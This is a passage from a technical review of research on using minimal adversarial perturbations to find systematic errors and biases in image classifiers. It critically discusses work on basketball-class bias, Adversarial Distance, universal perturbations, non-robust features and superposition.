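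In Stock and Cisse's results, adding criticisms helped only with the attack, although they also conclude that it always helps. Swapping three prototypes for criticisms lowered the success rate by 2.5 points with MMD-critic and by 3.1 points with the probability baseline. In any case, the task measures how well a few images represent a class, and criticisms could represent it well without sharing a cause of error.

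### The basketball images

To look for biases, Stock and Cisse inspected prototypes and criticisms from ImageNet's basketball class and counted the people in them:

| Images | At least one black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

They conclude that the classifier treats images with black people as typical of basketball, even though the training images for the class are balanced. They suggest, but did not test, that this happens because black people appear more often in this class than in ImageNet's other classes.

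The reliability of these percentages depends on how many images they describe, but Stock and Cisse don't say how many were in the "reduced subset" they inspected. The percentages are consistent with as few as nine prototypes and ten criticisms, or with fifty of each. If nine prototypes were drawn at random from the training images, seven or more would include a black person about 12% of the time. With fifty, an excess as large as the one in the table would almost never happen by chance.

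Skin colour may also be correlated with something else in the photographs, such as professional uniforms. Stock and Cisse examined one correctly labelled image with LIME, a method that hides patches of a picture at random and fits a simple model to find which patches raise the score. They write in the text that the most important parts were the jersey and the player's skin colour, but in the caption to the same picture they list the writing on the jersey, followed by the ball.

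They therefore went beyond ImageNet and collected pairs of similar pictures from the internet in which the people's skin colour was the main visible difference. ResNet-101 classified every picture of a black person as "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels.

This follow-up is better evidence than the ranking because the pictures weren't used to find the pattern, and because the matching removes some of the differences in clothing and setting. But Stock and Cisse picked the pairs by hand, and they don't say how many they tried or whether they fixed the set before seeing the classifier's labels. Hand-picked pairs can show that such pairs exist, which is worth knowing about a deployed classifier, but we can't use them to estimate how often skin colour changes the label, because we don't know how many similar pairs would have received the same label.

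Stock and Cisse mention two more patterns with even less support. The classifier very often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball", and often labelled street lamps against a blue sky as "traffic light". The paper gives no error rates for either pattern, so both remain candidate failure modes.

### Fragile images that are not errors

A correctly labelled image can have a very small minimal perturbation, so ranking images by perturbation size will mix errors with correctly labelled images that are fragile. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, studied what the fragile images have in common. They replaced Stock and Cisse's step counts with the L2 size of the perturbation from a Carlini-Wagner attack. This measure is more accurate but takes 10 to 100 times as long to compute.

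People tended to find the fragile images unrepresentative. In a study with 400 workers, each worker repeatedly saw nine images of one class and picked either the best or the worst example. For MNIST digits, 25% of the "worst" picks were among the 10% of images with the smallest perturbations, compared with the 10% expected from random picking.

Some of these outliers are due more to the dataset than to the classifier. Carlini and colleagues found that many in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, were ambiguous and that several were mislabelled. ImageNet has the same problem on a larger scale. If a photograph of a wing is labelled "airliner" and the classifier predicts "wing", the mismatch is weak evidence of a fault in the classifier. Stock and Cisse showed each of ResNet-101's supposed mistakes to five people. When they counted a label as correct if at least four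 accepted it, the error rate fell from 22.69% to 9.47%.

The size of the minimal perturbation also depends on the class. In MNIST, the digit 1 is easy to classify and gets very high confidence, yet a small perbturbation can make the classifier read it as another digit. If we ranked all the digits together, smallest perturbation first, 1s would be overrepresented at the top of the list even though they aren't especially prone to error. Ranking images within each class, as Stock and Cisse did, avoids this.

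The ranking can also miss a distinctive group. Carlini and colleagues found that MNIST's 1s with serifs form a rare subgroup, which they identified partly by training with added noise so that the classifier couldn't memorise unusual examples. These digits were outliers under that test but fell in the better-represented half on the other measures, including perturbation size, so a search for small perturbations alone might have missed them.

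### Comparing groups that already have names

If a dataset records properties such as race or age, an analyst can compare perturbation sizes between groups without spotting a pattern by eye. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fairness Through Robustness* for several datasets, including UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. Five convolutional networks predicted each person's age band. In all five, images of black people were less robust than the rest, and images of Asian people were more robust.

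Other differences depended on the network, with the age bands 15–25 and over 60 relatively robust in some networks and relatively fragile in others. Nanda and colleagues infer that both the data and the learned boundary matter. After one pass through the face data, networks pretrained on ImageNet already had group differences, while a network trained from scratch had almost none, so some of the differences probably came from pretraining.

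The choice of attack had little effect on which groups looked fragile. In 708 of 755 comparisons, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack agreed on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest.

These results concern flipping perturbations, because Nanda and colleagues counted distances only for correctly classified images. They give a hypothetical example of a classifier that makes no mistakes, even though a perturbation of a given size would flip its predictions for 70% of one group and 30% of another. A fragile group therefore doesn't necessarily have a higher error rate.

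Their group score also mixes fragility with accuracy. For each distance, it takes the share of the whole group that is both correctly classified and further than that distance from the boundary, then combines these shares over all distances. A group with more errors therefore scores as less robust even if its correctly classified images lie just as far from the boundary as other groups' do. A low score is a reasonable warning sign, but it could reflect fragility, errors or both.

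The direction of a group difference also depends on the task. Images with black people were among the most robust in ImageNet's basketball class but among the least robust when networks estimated age.

### Adjusting for confidence

Confident predictions usually lie further from the decision boundary, so a ranking by raw size will mostly put low-confidence predictions at the top. A developer can find those without running an attack. Bennette and colleagues wanted the opposite kind of error, where the classifier is confident and wrong, and they adjusted the size accordingly. Their Adversarial Distance is

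AdvDist(x) = MAE(x, x′) − F(p)

Here x′ is the altered image, which Bennette and colleagues computed with the Boundary Attack. MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average change per pixel (the L1 size divided by the number of pixels). F(p) is the size expected for a prediction with confidence p. To estimate it, they plotted size against confidence for every image in the evaluation set and fitted a smooth curve with LOESS, which runs a small regression around each point. These calculations don't require the true labels.

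As a made-up example of the adjustment, suppose the classifier labels photograph A "cat" with 95% confidence, and an average change of 0.004 per pixel flips the label. If predictions at that confidence typically need a change of 0.010, A's Adversarial Distance is 0.004 − 0.010 = −0.006. Photograph B has 70% confidence and needs a change of only 0.003, but the typical change at 70% is 0.004, so its Adversarial Distance is −0.001. Ranking by raw size would put B first, but Adversarial Distance puts A first because A is much easier to flip than its confidence suggests.

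The search then sends the images with the lowest values to a person, who supplies the true labels. Bennette and colleagues expected many of these images to be misclassified because they suspected that the predictions for them relied on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse.

### The Standardized Discovery Ratio

Even if a classifier's confidence is accurate, 30% of its predictions at 70% confidence will be wrong, so finding those errors is not surprising. Maurer and Bennette therefore proposed the Standardized Discovery Ratio in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018). They adapted it from the standardized mortality ratio, which compares the number of deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk.

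The ratio divides the number of errors found by the number expected from the classifier's confidence:

SDR = errors found / Σ(1 − p)

The sum is over all the predictions the person checked. Twenty predictions at 90% confidence should include 20 × 0.1 = 2 errors, so finding 8 gives a ratio of 4. Twenty predictions at 70% confidence should include 6 errors, so finding 6 gives a ratio of 1.

A single search can produce a high ratio by luck. Even with perfectly accurate confidence, twenty predictions at 90% would contain four or more errors about 13% of the time, giving a ratio of at least 2. Bennette and colleagues prove that if the expected ratio exceeds 1 for a random sample, the classifier must be overconfident at some confidence level. They note that the proof doesn't apply to images picked by a search, where a high ratio only suggests overconfidence.

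### Three planted faults

Bennette and colleagues tested the search on three classifiers, each with a fault that they had introduced on purpose:

| Dataset | Task | Planted fault | Predictions searched | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle13 | Cat or dog | No black cats in training | "Cat" | 81% | 81% |
| CelebA | Male or female | Trained in colour, tested in grey | "Male" | 98% | 81% |
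| UT-Zap50K | Shoe or other footwear | Overfitting: 75 passes through the data, where 25 would do | "Not shoe" | 98% | 94% |

Before the search, they adjusted each classifier's confidence with temperature scaling, which rescales the scores so that confidence better matches accuracy on validation images. They wanted to ensure that the search found more than ordinary miscalibration. The scaling could not have corrected the CelebA classifier's confidence on grey images, though, because the classifier was still 98% accurate on its validation set.

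They repeated each search 1,000 times. Each time, they drew 2,000 random test images that the classifier had assigned to the searched class with more than 65% confidence, and checked 50 of them. The rival searches chose images at random, chose the least confident predictions, or used one of two earlier algorithms that look for errors within clusters of similar images, one by Lakkaraju and colleagues and the other by Bansal and Weld.

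Adversarial Distance had the highest average ratio on all three datasets. On the cat-and-dog data, it found errors at about four times the expected rate after 20 queries, while the other methods stayed close to the expected rate. On CelebA, the other methods reached nearly twice the expected rate, probably because the switch to grey had made the classifier so overconfident that almost any search would find more errors than expected.

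The advantage shrank as the search went on. On the cat-and-dog data, the ratio fell from 4 after 20 queries to 2.2 after 50. Because the ratio is cumulative, this drop would mean that the last 30 queries found errors only at the expected rate, if the checked images had similar confidence throughout. Bennette and colleagues suggest using the method to find the first few errors and then switching to a model that learns from them.

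The low-confidence search and Bansal and Weld's search found more errors in total than Adversarial Distance, as expected, since they pick doubtful predictions. The fairest comparison is with random search, which checked images with similar confidence to those Adversarial Distance picked but found fewer errors. So perturbation size added information that confidence lacked, at least for these classifiers.

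The 1,000 repetitions make the averages precise, but they all reuse one classifier per dataset and overlapping samples of the same test images. They don't show how much the result would vary with a retrained classifier or with a fault that nobody had planted.

### How people named the light-fur pattern

The ranking produced a list of images, and people had to work out what the errors had in common. Bennette and colleagues saw a pattern of pale dogs and pale backgrounds in the first six errors from the cat-and-dog search, and ran LIME on each picture. The patches LIME identified as important were light-coloured, but for some pictures it found no patch above its default threshold.

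Another example suggests that pale areas outside the fur also affected the classification. In a photograph of a dog with a person's hand in view, the classifier seemed to rely on the pale hand when it labelled the image "cat". After the perturbation, it labelled the image "dog", and LIME highlighted the dark nose. Bennette and colleagues examined one correcting perturbation per dataset and did not compare perturbations across images.

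They also knew what to look for, because they had removed the black cats themselves and could expect a link between paleness and "cat". A pattern that nobody has planted is much harder to recognise. They don't report how many of the correctly classified dogs were pale, so we can't say that paleness raised the error rate.

Unlike Stock and Cisse, they did not collect further images to check the pattern. The repeated searches test whether low Adversarial Distance predicts errors, not whether light fur does. The search also covered only images that the classifier labelled "cat", so it could not find black cats labelled "dog", which are perhaps the most direct result of leaving black cats out of training.

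### Other types of data

Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, extended the method beyond images by replacing the Boundary Attack, which was designed for images. They queried the original classifier at 50,000 artificial data points and trained a small neural network to imitate its confidence. They then used the small network's gradients to choose each step, stopping once the original classifier changed its label.

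They applied this to support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on three datasets with deliberately biased training data, and ran each search 100 times. The results varied a great deal:

- On sentences from film reviews and plot summaries, which the classifier had to label subjective or objective, the ratio stayed near 1. The classifier was hardly overconfident for the searched class despite the biased training, so there was little to find.
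- On speech sounds, the ratio quickly reached about 2 and stayed there. The search from Maurer and Bennette's earlier paper, which learns from the errors it has already found, eventually did as well.
- On yeast proteins, the ratio was high at first and then fell, as it had for images.

The generalised search had the highest average ratio in all three cases. But these datasets had between two and ten features, and Bennette, Dufek and colleagues expect the imitation step to work less well as the number of features grows. Reviewers asked how the method would perform on classifiers trained to resist attacks, but the researchers ran out of time to test this.

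### Later tests of the ranking

Nobody appears to have repeated the basketball or light-fur findings on newer classifiers, but other researchers have tested the underlying idea that easily flipped predictions are more often wrong.

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) sorted the test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet by the L2 size of their minimal perturbations and divided each set into ten equal groups. Accuracy rose with perturbation size on all three. Confidence was always higher than accuracy, and the gap was generally widest for the images easiest to flip. ImageNet was a partial exception, since confidence was relatively accurate for its most easily flipped images.

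Qin and colleagues also trained each network five times and found that predictions for fragile images varied more between runs. If an error disappears when the same network is retrained on the same images, chance in training probably contributed to it, and a gap in the training data, such as missing black cats, is a less likely explanation.

The most recent test gives a mixed answer. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, used the L∞ size of the minimal perturbation to predict whether a classification is wrong, and compared it with the classifier's own confidence. The scores below are the probability that a randomly chosen error ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct prediction, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

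| Dataset and network | Perturbation size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.9585 | 0.9373 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.9480 | 0.9412 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.8928 | 0.8935 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.8635 | 0.8693 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.8465 | 0.8679 |

Perturbation size was a better guide to errors than confidence on CIFAR-10, about as good on CIFAR-100 and worse on ImageNet. These networks were all trained with Radius Aware Training, which pushes correctly classified images away from the decision boundary and misclassified ones towards it. With ordinary training, size still scored higher than confidence for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, at 0.9261 against 0.8980.

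The ImageNet result doesn't rule out Adversarial Distance, which uses perturbation size to correct confidence rather than replace it. When Yan and Weng looked at high-confidence predictions separately, every method was worse at detecting errors, but the one using perturbation size worsened the least. This fits what Bennette and colleagues found. The detection scores come from older convolutional networks. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, Yan and Weng show only that misclassified ImageNet images tend to have smaller perturbations.

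On CIFAR-10, a rough estimate from a single gradient scored almost as well as DeepFool, a more accurate attack (0.9574 versus 0.9583), and processed 825 images per second rather than 6. Stock and Cisse's step counts may therefore have been precise enough for ranking, but comparing directions would require a better attack.

Yan and Weng also partially answer the question from the 2021 reviewers. When they trained a ResNet-18 on attacked images, a common defence, the median perturbation grew from 0.00089 to 0.0033 for correct predictions and from 0.00017 to 0.00049 for errors. The detection score barely changed, falling from 0.8293 to 0.8249. The defence was mild, with training perturbations of at most 0.001, but the medians still changed too much for a developer to reuse one classifier's cut-off for "suspiciously small" on another.

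## Why would different images share a perturbation?

A minimal L2 perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle. Otherwise, we could slide its endpoint along the boundary and get closer to the original image. The perturbation therefore points along the boundary's normal at that point, so when two images have similar minimal perturbations, the boundary has a similar orientation near both.

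The minimal perturbation points exactly along the boundary's normal only in ideal conditions. Under the L∞ norm, it depends on the signs of the normal's entries rather than their sizes. Limits on pixel values can also push it away from the normal, and attacks such as DeepFool only approximate the minimal perturbation.

The direction of a minimal perturbation also depends on which side of the boundary the image is on. Suppose a single flat boundary separates "cat" from "dog". A correctly labelled dog and a dog mislabelled "cat" lie on opposite sides of it, so the perturbation that flips the first and the one that corrects the second have a cosine similarity of −1. An analyst who mixes the two kinds could conclude that they are unrelated, even though they cross the same boundary.

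The decision boundary might face the same direction near several images because the classifier has learned one faulty rule, such as treating paleness as evidence for "cat". But the boundary also faces similar directions near thousands of unrelated photographs, and researchers disagree about why.

### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that alters the label of many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, build it up from minimal perturbations, subject to a limit ξ on its length:

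1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to an image x. If the label changes, move on to the next image.
3. If it doesn't, use DeepFool to find the smallest further change that takes x + v across the boundary, and add this change to v.
4. If v is now longer than ξ, replace it with the nearest vector within the limit.
5. Keep passing through the images until v changes the labels of a chosen share of them.

The limit on length makes the result informative. If 100 images each needed a change of length 50 and the changes were all perpendicular, a single v that worked for every image would need a length of 50 × √100 = 500. If the changes all pointed the same way, a length of 50 would be enough.

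Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 held-out images. They set ξ to about 4% of the size of an average image. The table gives the fooling rate, which is the percentage of images whose label changed:

| Network | L∞, images used to compute v | L∞, held-out images | L2, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.6% |
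| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The perturbations worked almost as well on new images as on those used to compute them. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, one for every two classes, changed GoogLeNet's label for more than 30% of the held-out images.

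Perpendicular minimal perturbations can't explain these results. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need an L2 length of about 20,000 to change a typical image's label, which is √d times the length of the minimal perturbation, where d is the number of values in the image. Since d is around 150,000, the minimal perturbation has a length of about 50. If these perturbations were perpendicular, a v of length 2,000 could combine about (2,000/50)² = 1,600 of them, one for each of 16% of the images used to compute v. On new images, v would do no better than random noise of the same length, which changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels.

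The calculation also shows that a universal perturbation, though small compared with a photograph, is about 40 times as long as a typical minimal one. An analyst would compare the directions of the minimal ones.

A network can have more than one universal perturbation. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reran the algorithm with the images in different orders, they got five perturbations for GoogLeNet that looked alike in texture but had pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.1. Two analysts using the same classifier and photographs could therefore get nearly perpendicular directions, neither of which would be the classifier's only weakness shared across images.

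Universal perturbations also transfer between networks. Under L∞, a perturbation computed for one of the six networks changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of the labels of another. Transfer was usually strongest between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. This suggests that some shared directions come from the training data or from design features common to the networks, rather than from chance in training one network.

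Some of the new labels were more common than others. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and those within a cluster mostly pointed to the same label. The researchers suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. If so, we may learn more from a shared direction about the label it leads to than about the images it starts from.

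### How boundary normals line up

To compare the boundary near different images directly, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a minimal perturbation for each validation image, scaled it to length 1 and made it a column of a matrix. They then computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the columns lie along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For example, a matrix with two identical columns has singular values of 1.41 and 0, because one direction accounts for both columns, while a matrix with two perpendicular columns has singular values of 1 and 1.

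The singular values of CaffeNet's normals fell faster than those of random unit vectors, so most of the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have. To check this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 leading singular vectors and added it to images not used in the analysis. This changed the classifier's label for nearly 38% of the images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same length.

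This is good evidence that the boundary's directions near one set of images carry over to another, but weaker evidence that the images share causes of error. Singular values ignore sign, so two opposite unit columns give the same singular values, 1.41 and 0, as two identical ones. A 100-dimensional subspace also contains many different perturbations. The random noise in the comparison had no spatial structure, so some of the gap might come from CaffeNet being sensitive to smooth or repetitive patterns in general. Noise with the same texture as the normals would have been a stricter control.

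In another comparison, the sum of the images' minimal perturbations was much less effective than a universal perturbation of the same length, possibly because perturbations from opposite sides of a boundary cancel out. Averaging perturbations to find their common element could therefore remove it.

Later work found that shared normals are only part of the explanation and that the boundary's curvature also matters. If an image lies inside a circular boundary of radius 5, at a distance of 1 from the nearest point, a step at right angles to the minimal perturbation reaches the boundary after 3 units. If the radius is 13 and the image is at the same distance from the boundary, the boundary curves less and the step takes 5 units, while a step parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it.

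*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) reports that universal perturbations lie in directions where the boundary curves this way around most images, including validation images. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) also finds that images largely share these directions, and points out that this geometry implies that universal perturbations exist. According to the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), most of a universal perturbation's energy (its squared length) lies in the subspace of shared, highly curved directions.

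A universal perturbation can change an image's label while being perpendicular to that image's own minimal perturbation. A high fooling rate therefore doesn't show that the images' minimal perturbations are alike. An analyst has to compare them directly to find out.

### Patterns that predict the label

The geometry describes the boundary's shape, but not what the classifier learned that gave it that shape. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace shared perturbations to the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive when an attacker adds the most damaging allowed perturbation to each image. A useful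 feature that isn't robust is called a non-robust feature.

Suppose every photograph of a dog contained a checkerboard pattern with a strength of 0.01, too faint to notice, and every photograph of a cat contained the reverse pattern. A classifier could separate the two classes perfectly with this pattern, but a change of 0.02 per pixel would turn the dog's pattern into the cat's. Ilyas and colleagues argue that real datasets contain many such patterns, and that classifiers learn them because ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label.

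They tested this by training a network on images that all look mislabelled. They took a trained classifier, perturbed each training image slightly until the classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, and then recorded that wrong label as the correct one. In one version they chose the new label at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that all images of one class received the same new label. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones:

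| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible objects are misleading. If every dog is relabeled "horse", a network that learns what dogs look like will label the dogs in the test set "horse". The new network could reach 43.7% only by learning something from the perturbations that also predicts the labels of ordinary photographs.

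This would explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images made with the fixed rule. The original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

Different images may have similar perturbations because an attack moves them towards the same new label. If it moves a terrier and a teapot towards "cat", both images may gain the same faint cat-like patterns. A group of similar perturbations might therefore not reflect a shared cause of error. To look for one, an analyst would at least have to compare perturbations of images that start with the same label and end with the same new label.

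### Objections to the relabelling experiment

The new network may have learned from visible features, because an attack can also strengthen these slightly. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images using only ten features known to be robust. With random labels, it scored 23.5% on the ordinary test set, well above chance. The new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, so robust features could account for more of its accuracy than Goh's comparison with 88% suggests. The 88% appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. With the fixed rule, the linear classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance, so this objection doesn't affect the 43.7%.

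Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbations. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept the 18,768 training images it mislabelled, with their wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace concludes that wrong labels leak information about the classifier that produced them, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of this.

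Ilyas and colleagues reply that this leakage consists of features, as they had claimed. A half-trained classifier might label a horse on grass "frog" because it links green backgrounds with frogs, and a second network trained on such mistakes can learn the same link. If ordinary mistakes already show which patterns a classifier relies on, a developer looking for systematic errors might find those patterns without computing any perturbations, given enough labelled images.

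*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some perturbations contain no such features. Nakkiran searched for changes that fool one network but not ten others trained in the same way. Under L∞, his perturbations made the target network predict the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network did so only 0.8% of the time. Perturbations from a standard attack transferred to the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment, training on the standard attack's images gave 23.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set, while training on his own images gave 2.5%.

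Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no fragile patterns, at least by any definition he considers reasonable. Each image is almost entirely black or white, and 10% of the images are mislabelled. A linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data.

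Ilyas and colleagues accept both results. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also say that if a perturbation doesn't transfer to other networks and a new network can't learn anything from it, that supports the link between transfer and learning. So a perturbation can reflect a pattern in the data or a quirk of one trained network. As with individual errors, an analyst can check which is more likely by retraining the network and seeing whether the shared direction is still there.

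Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They built one dataset from the features of an ordinary classifier and another from those of a robust one. They trained networks on each, both with labels and with three methods that learn from unlabelled images, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They then trained a final linear layer with labels to measure how much each network had learned. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust dataset gave only 30.7% of the accuracy obtained from natural images under the least favourable method, while the robust dataset gave 79.1%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

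Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This follows partly from their definition, which rates a feature by the training method that uses it least. A shortcut still matters to a developer who needs to know why a particular classifier fails, even if other kinds of network wouldn't use it. But if a shared direction disappears under another training method, collecting more photographs may not be the right fix.

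### Human-identifiable features

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. But Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, think the static in perturbations partly hides features people can recognise. They took 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes, and made ten copies of each with different random noise. They used 270 networks to compute perturbations for every copy, then averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. Each average therefore combines perturbations from many networks for one photograph, whereas a search for systematic errors compares one network's perturbations across many photographs.

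The averaged perturbations often showed the object's outline with its brightness reversed. For one of the attacks, people who saw only these perturbations chose the right class from a list of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% by guessing. The averages must therefore have contained recognisable information about the object. A classifier tested in the same way on perturbations from a single network did no better than chance.

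The averaged perturbations were also stronger. Four test networks labelled 81.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Changing each pixel by 0.02 reduced this to 63.3% when the signs of the changes came from one network's perturbation, and to 13.2% when they came from the average. When Menn and colleagues applied the averaged change only inside the object's outline, accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. When they applied it only to the background, which covered a larger area, accuracy was between 60.6% and 69.0%.

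Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect, because the perturbation partly cancels the evidence for the correct class. When they targeted a particular wrong label, they sometimes saw new features instead. For example, a hen perturbed toward the label "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. They chose closely related classes for this test because the perturbations that turn a car into a snake vary so much across networks that their average shows little.

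But averaging over 270 networks is a poor way to diagnose one of them, because it removes what is peculiar to each network, which may include the fault a developer is looking for. The masking effect also varies with the object's shape and position, so comparing raw pixels across photographs would run into the same problem as with the pale dogs in different halves of the picture.

A single network's perturbations are noisy. For the same photograph and network, different attacks gave perturbations with average cosine similarities between 0.13 and 0.31 within the object's outline. Averaging the perturbations over networks and noisy copies of the photograph raised the similarities to between 0.43 and 0.64. If two attacks produce such different perturbations for one image, an analyst can't expect high similarities between different images, even when the errors have the same cause.

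### Superposition

More recent work looks for the explanation in how networks represent features. A layer with 20 units has at most 20 perpendicular directions, so if it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates the others that overlap with it, which causes little trouble as long as few features are active at once.

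An attacker can add up these small effects. Suppose 400 features each overlap with the feature "cat" by 0.1, and each has its own input. Raising every one of the 400 inputs by 0.05 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2 to the "cat" reading. This perturbation has an L2 length of 0.05 × √400 = 1. A change of the same length to the "cat" input alone would add only 1. The more effective perturbation looks like noise because it consists of many small changes unrelated to cats.

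*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. When the features were rarer in the data, the networks packed more of them into the same units and, apart from one dip, became easier to attack. Training the networks on attacked inputs reduced this superposition.

Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition directly in a full-sized network, so they measured how well a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity down into many rarely active features, could reconstruct the layers of several ResNet-18s. The reconstruction was better for networks trained to resist attacks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They know of no other explanation, but this kind of training might make a layer's activity simpler overall, and so easier to reconstruct however much the features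 overlap.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which appeared at a 2026 machine learning conference, predict the direction of the perturbation. They first study a small linear network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer. Let W be the matrix that maps the input to this layer, and let w_j and w_k be the directions from which the network reads classes j and k. The best L2 perturbation for raising class k above class j is then proportional to

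Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The input x doesn't appear in this formula, so every input moved from class j to class k has the same best perturbation. The perturbations found by actual attacks were close to the predicted ones, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the gradient of a linear network already points roughly in the predicted direction.

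Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting points. When the features in the data were independent, the networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one to the other. When correlations in the data made every network arrange the features in nearly the same way, 98% of attacks transferred.

They then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the final classification. They used the overlaps between the class directions to predict how each attack would affect the other classes, leaving out the original label and the new one. The table compares these predictions with the measured effects on CIFAR-10:

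| Dimensions of the narrow layer | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The prediction works best in the networks that have lost the most accuracy. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation also rose with compression, from 0.14 with light regularisation to 0.79 when heavy regularisation reduced the representation to about six dimensions. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was still 0.34 with as many dimensions as classes. These tests cover only overlaps between classes in the last layer, so superposition in earlier layers could explain more.

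### Superposition or non-robust features?

Both accounts can explain why perturbations transfer. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared patterns in the data, and Stevinson and colleagues to a shared arrangement of features, which depends on correlations in the data. To explain the relabelling experiment, Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations activate combinations of features the network really uses, so a second network can learn from them, but they did not test this.

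The experiments on small linear networks can't show which account is right. Stevinson and colleagues recompute the true class after each perturbation and count an attack as successful only if that class hasn't changed. Every input value is real evidence for some class, so the inputs can contain few of the fragile but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This shows that superposition caused the failures in this task, but photographs may also contain non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and they present it as a complement to the feature account.

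Which explanation is correct affects what a developer can learn from a shared perturbation. If the perturbation carries a non-robust feature, a real pattern in the photographs influences the label, and some photographs may contain that pattern in a misleading form. If it exploits superposition, it may activate a combination of features that no photograph contains, which is why Stevinson and colleagues expect such perturbations to lead away from natural images. The shared direction would then be a real property of the classifier but unrelated to its mistakes on natural images.

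### Shared directions without shared errors

Universal perturbations are the clearest case of a shared direction that isn't a systematic error. One fixed perturbation changed CaffeNet's labels on 93.3% of held-out images, far more than any useful classifier gets wrong on ordinary photographs. For most of those images, the perturbation leads to a mistake that the classifier doesn't make on the original image.

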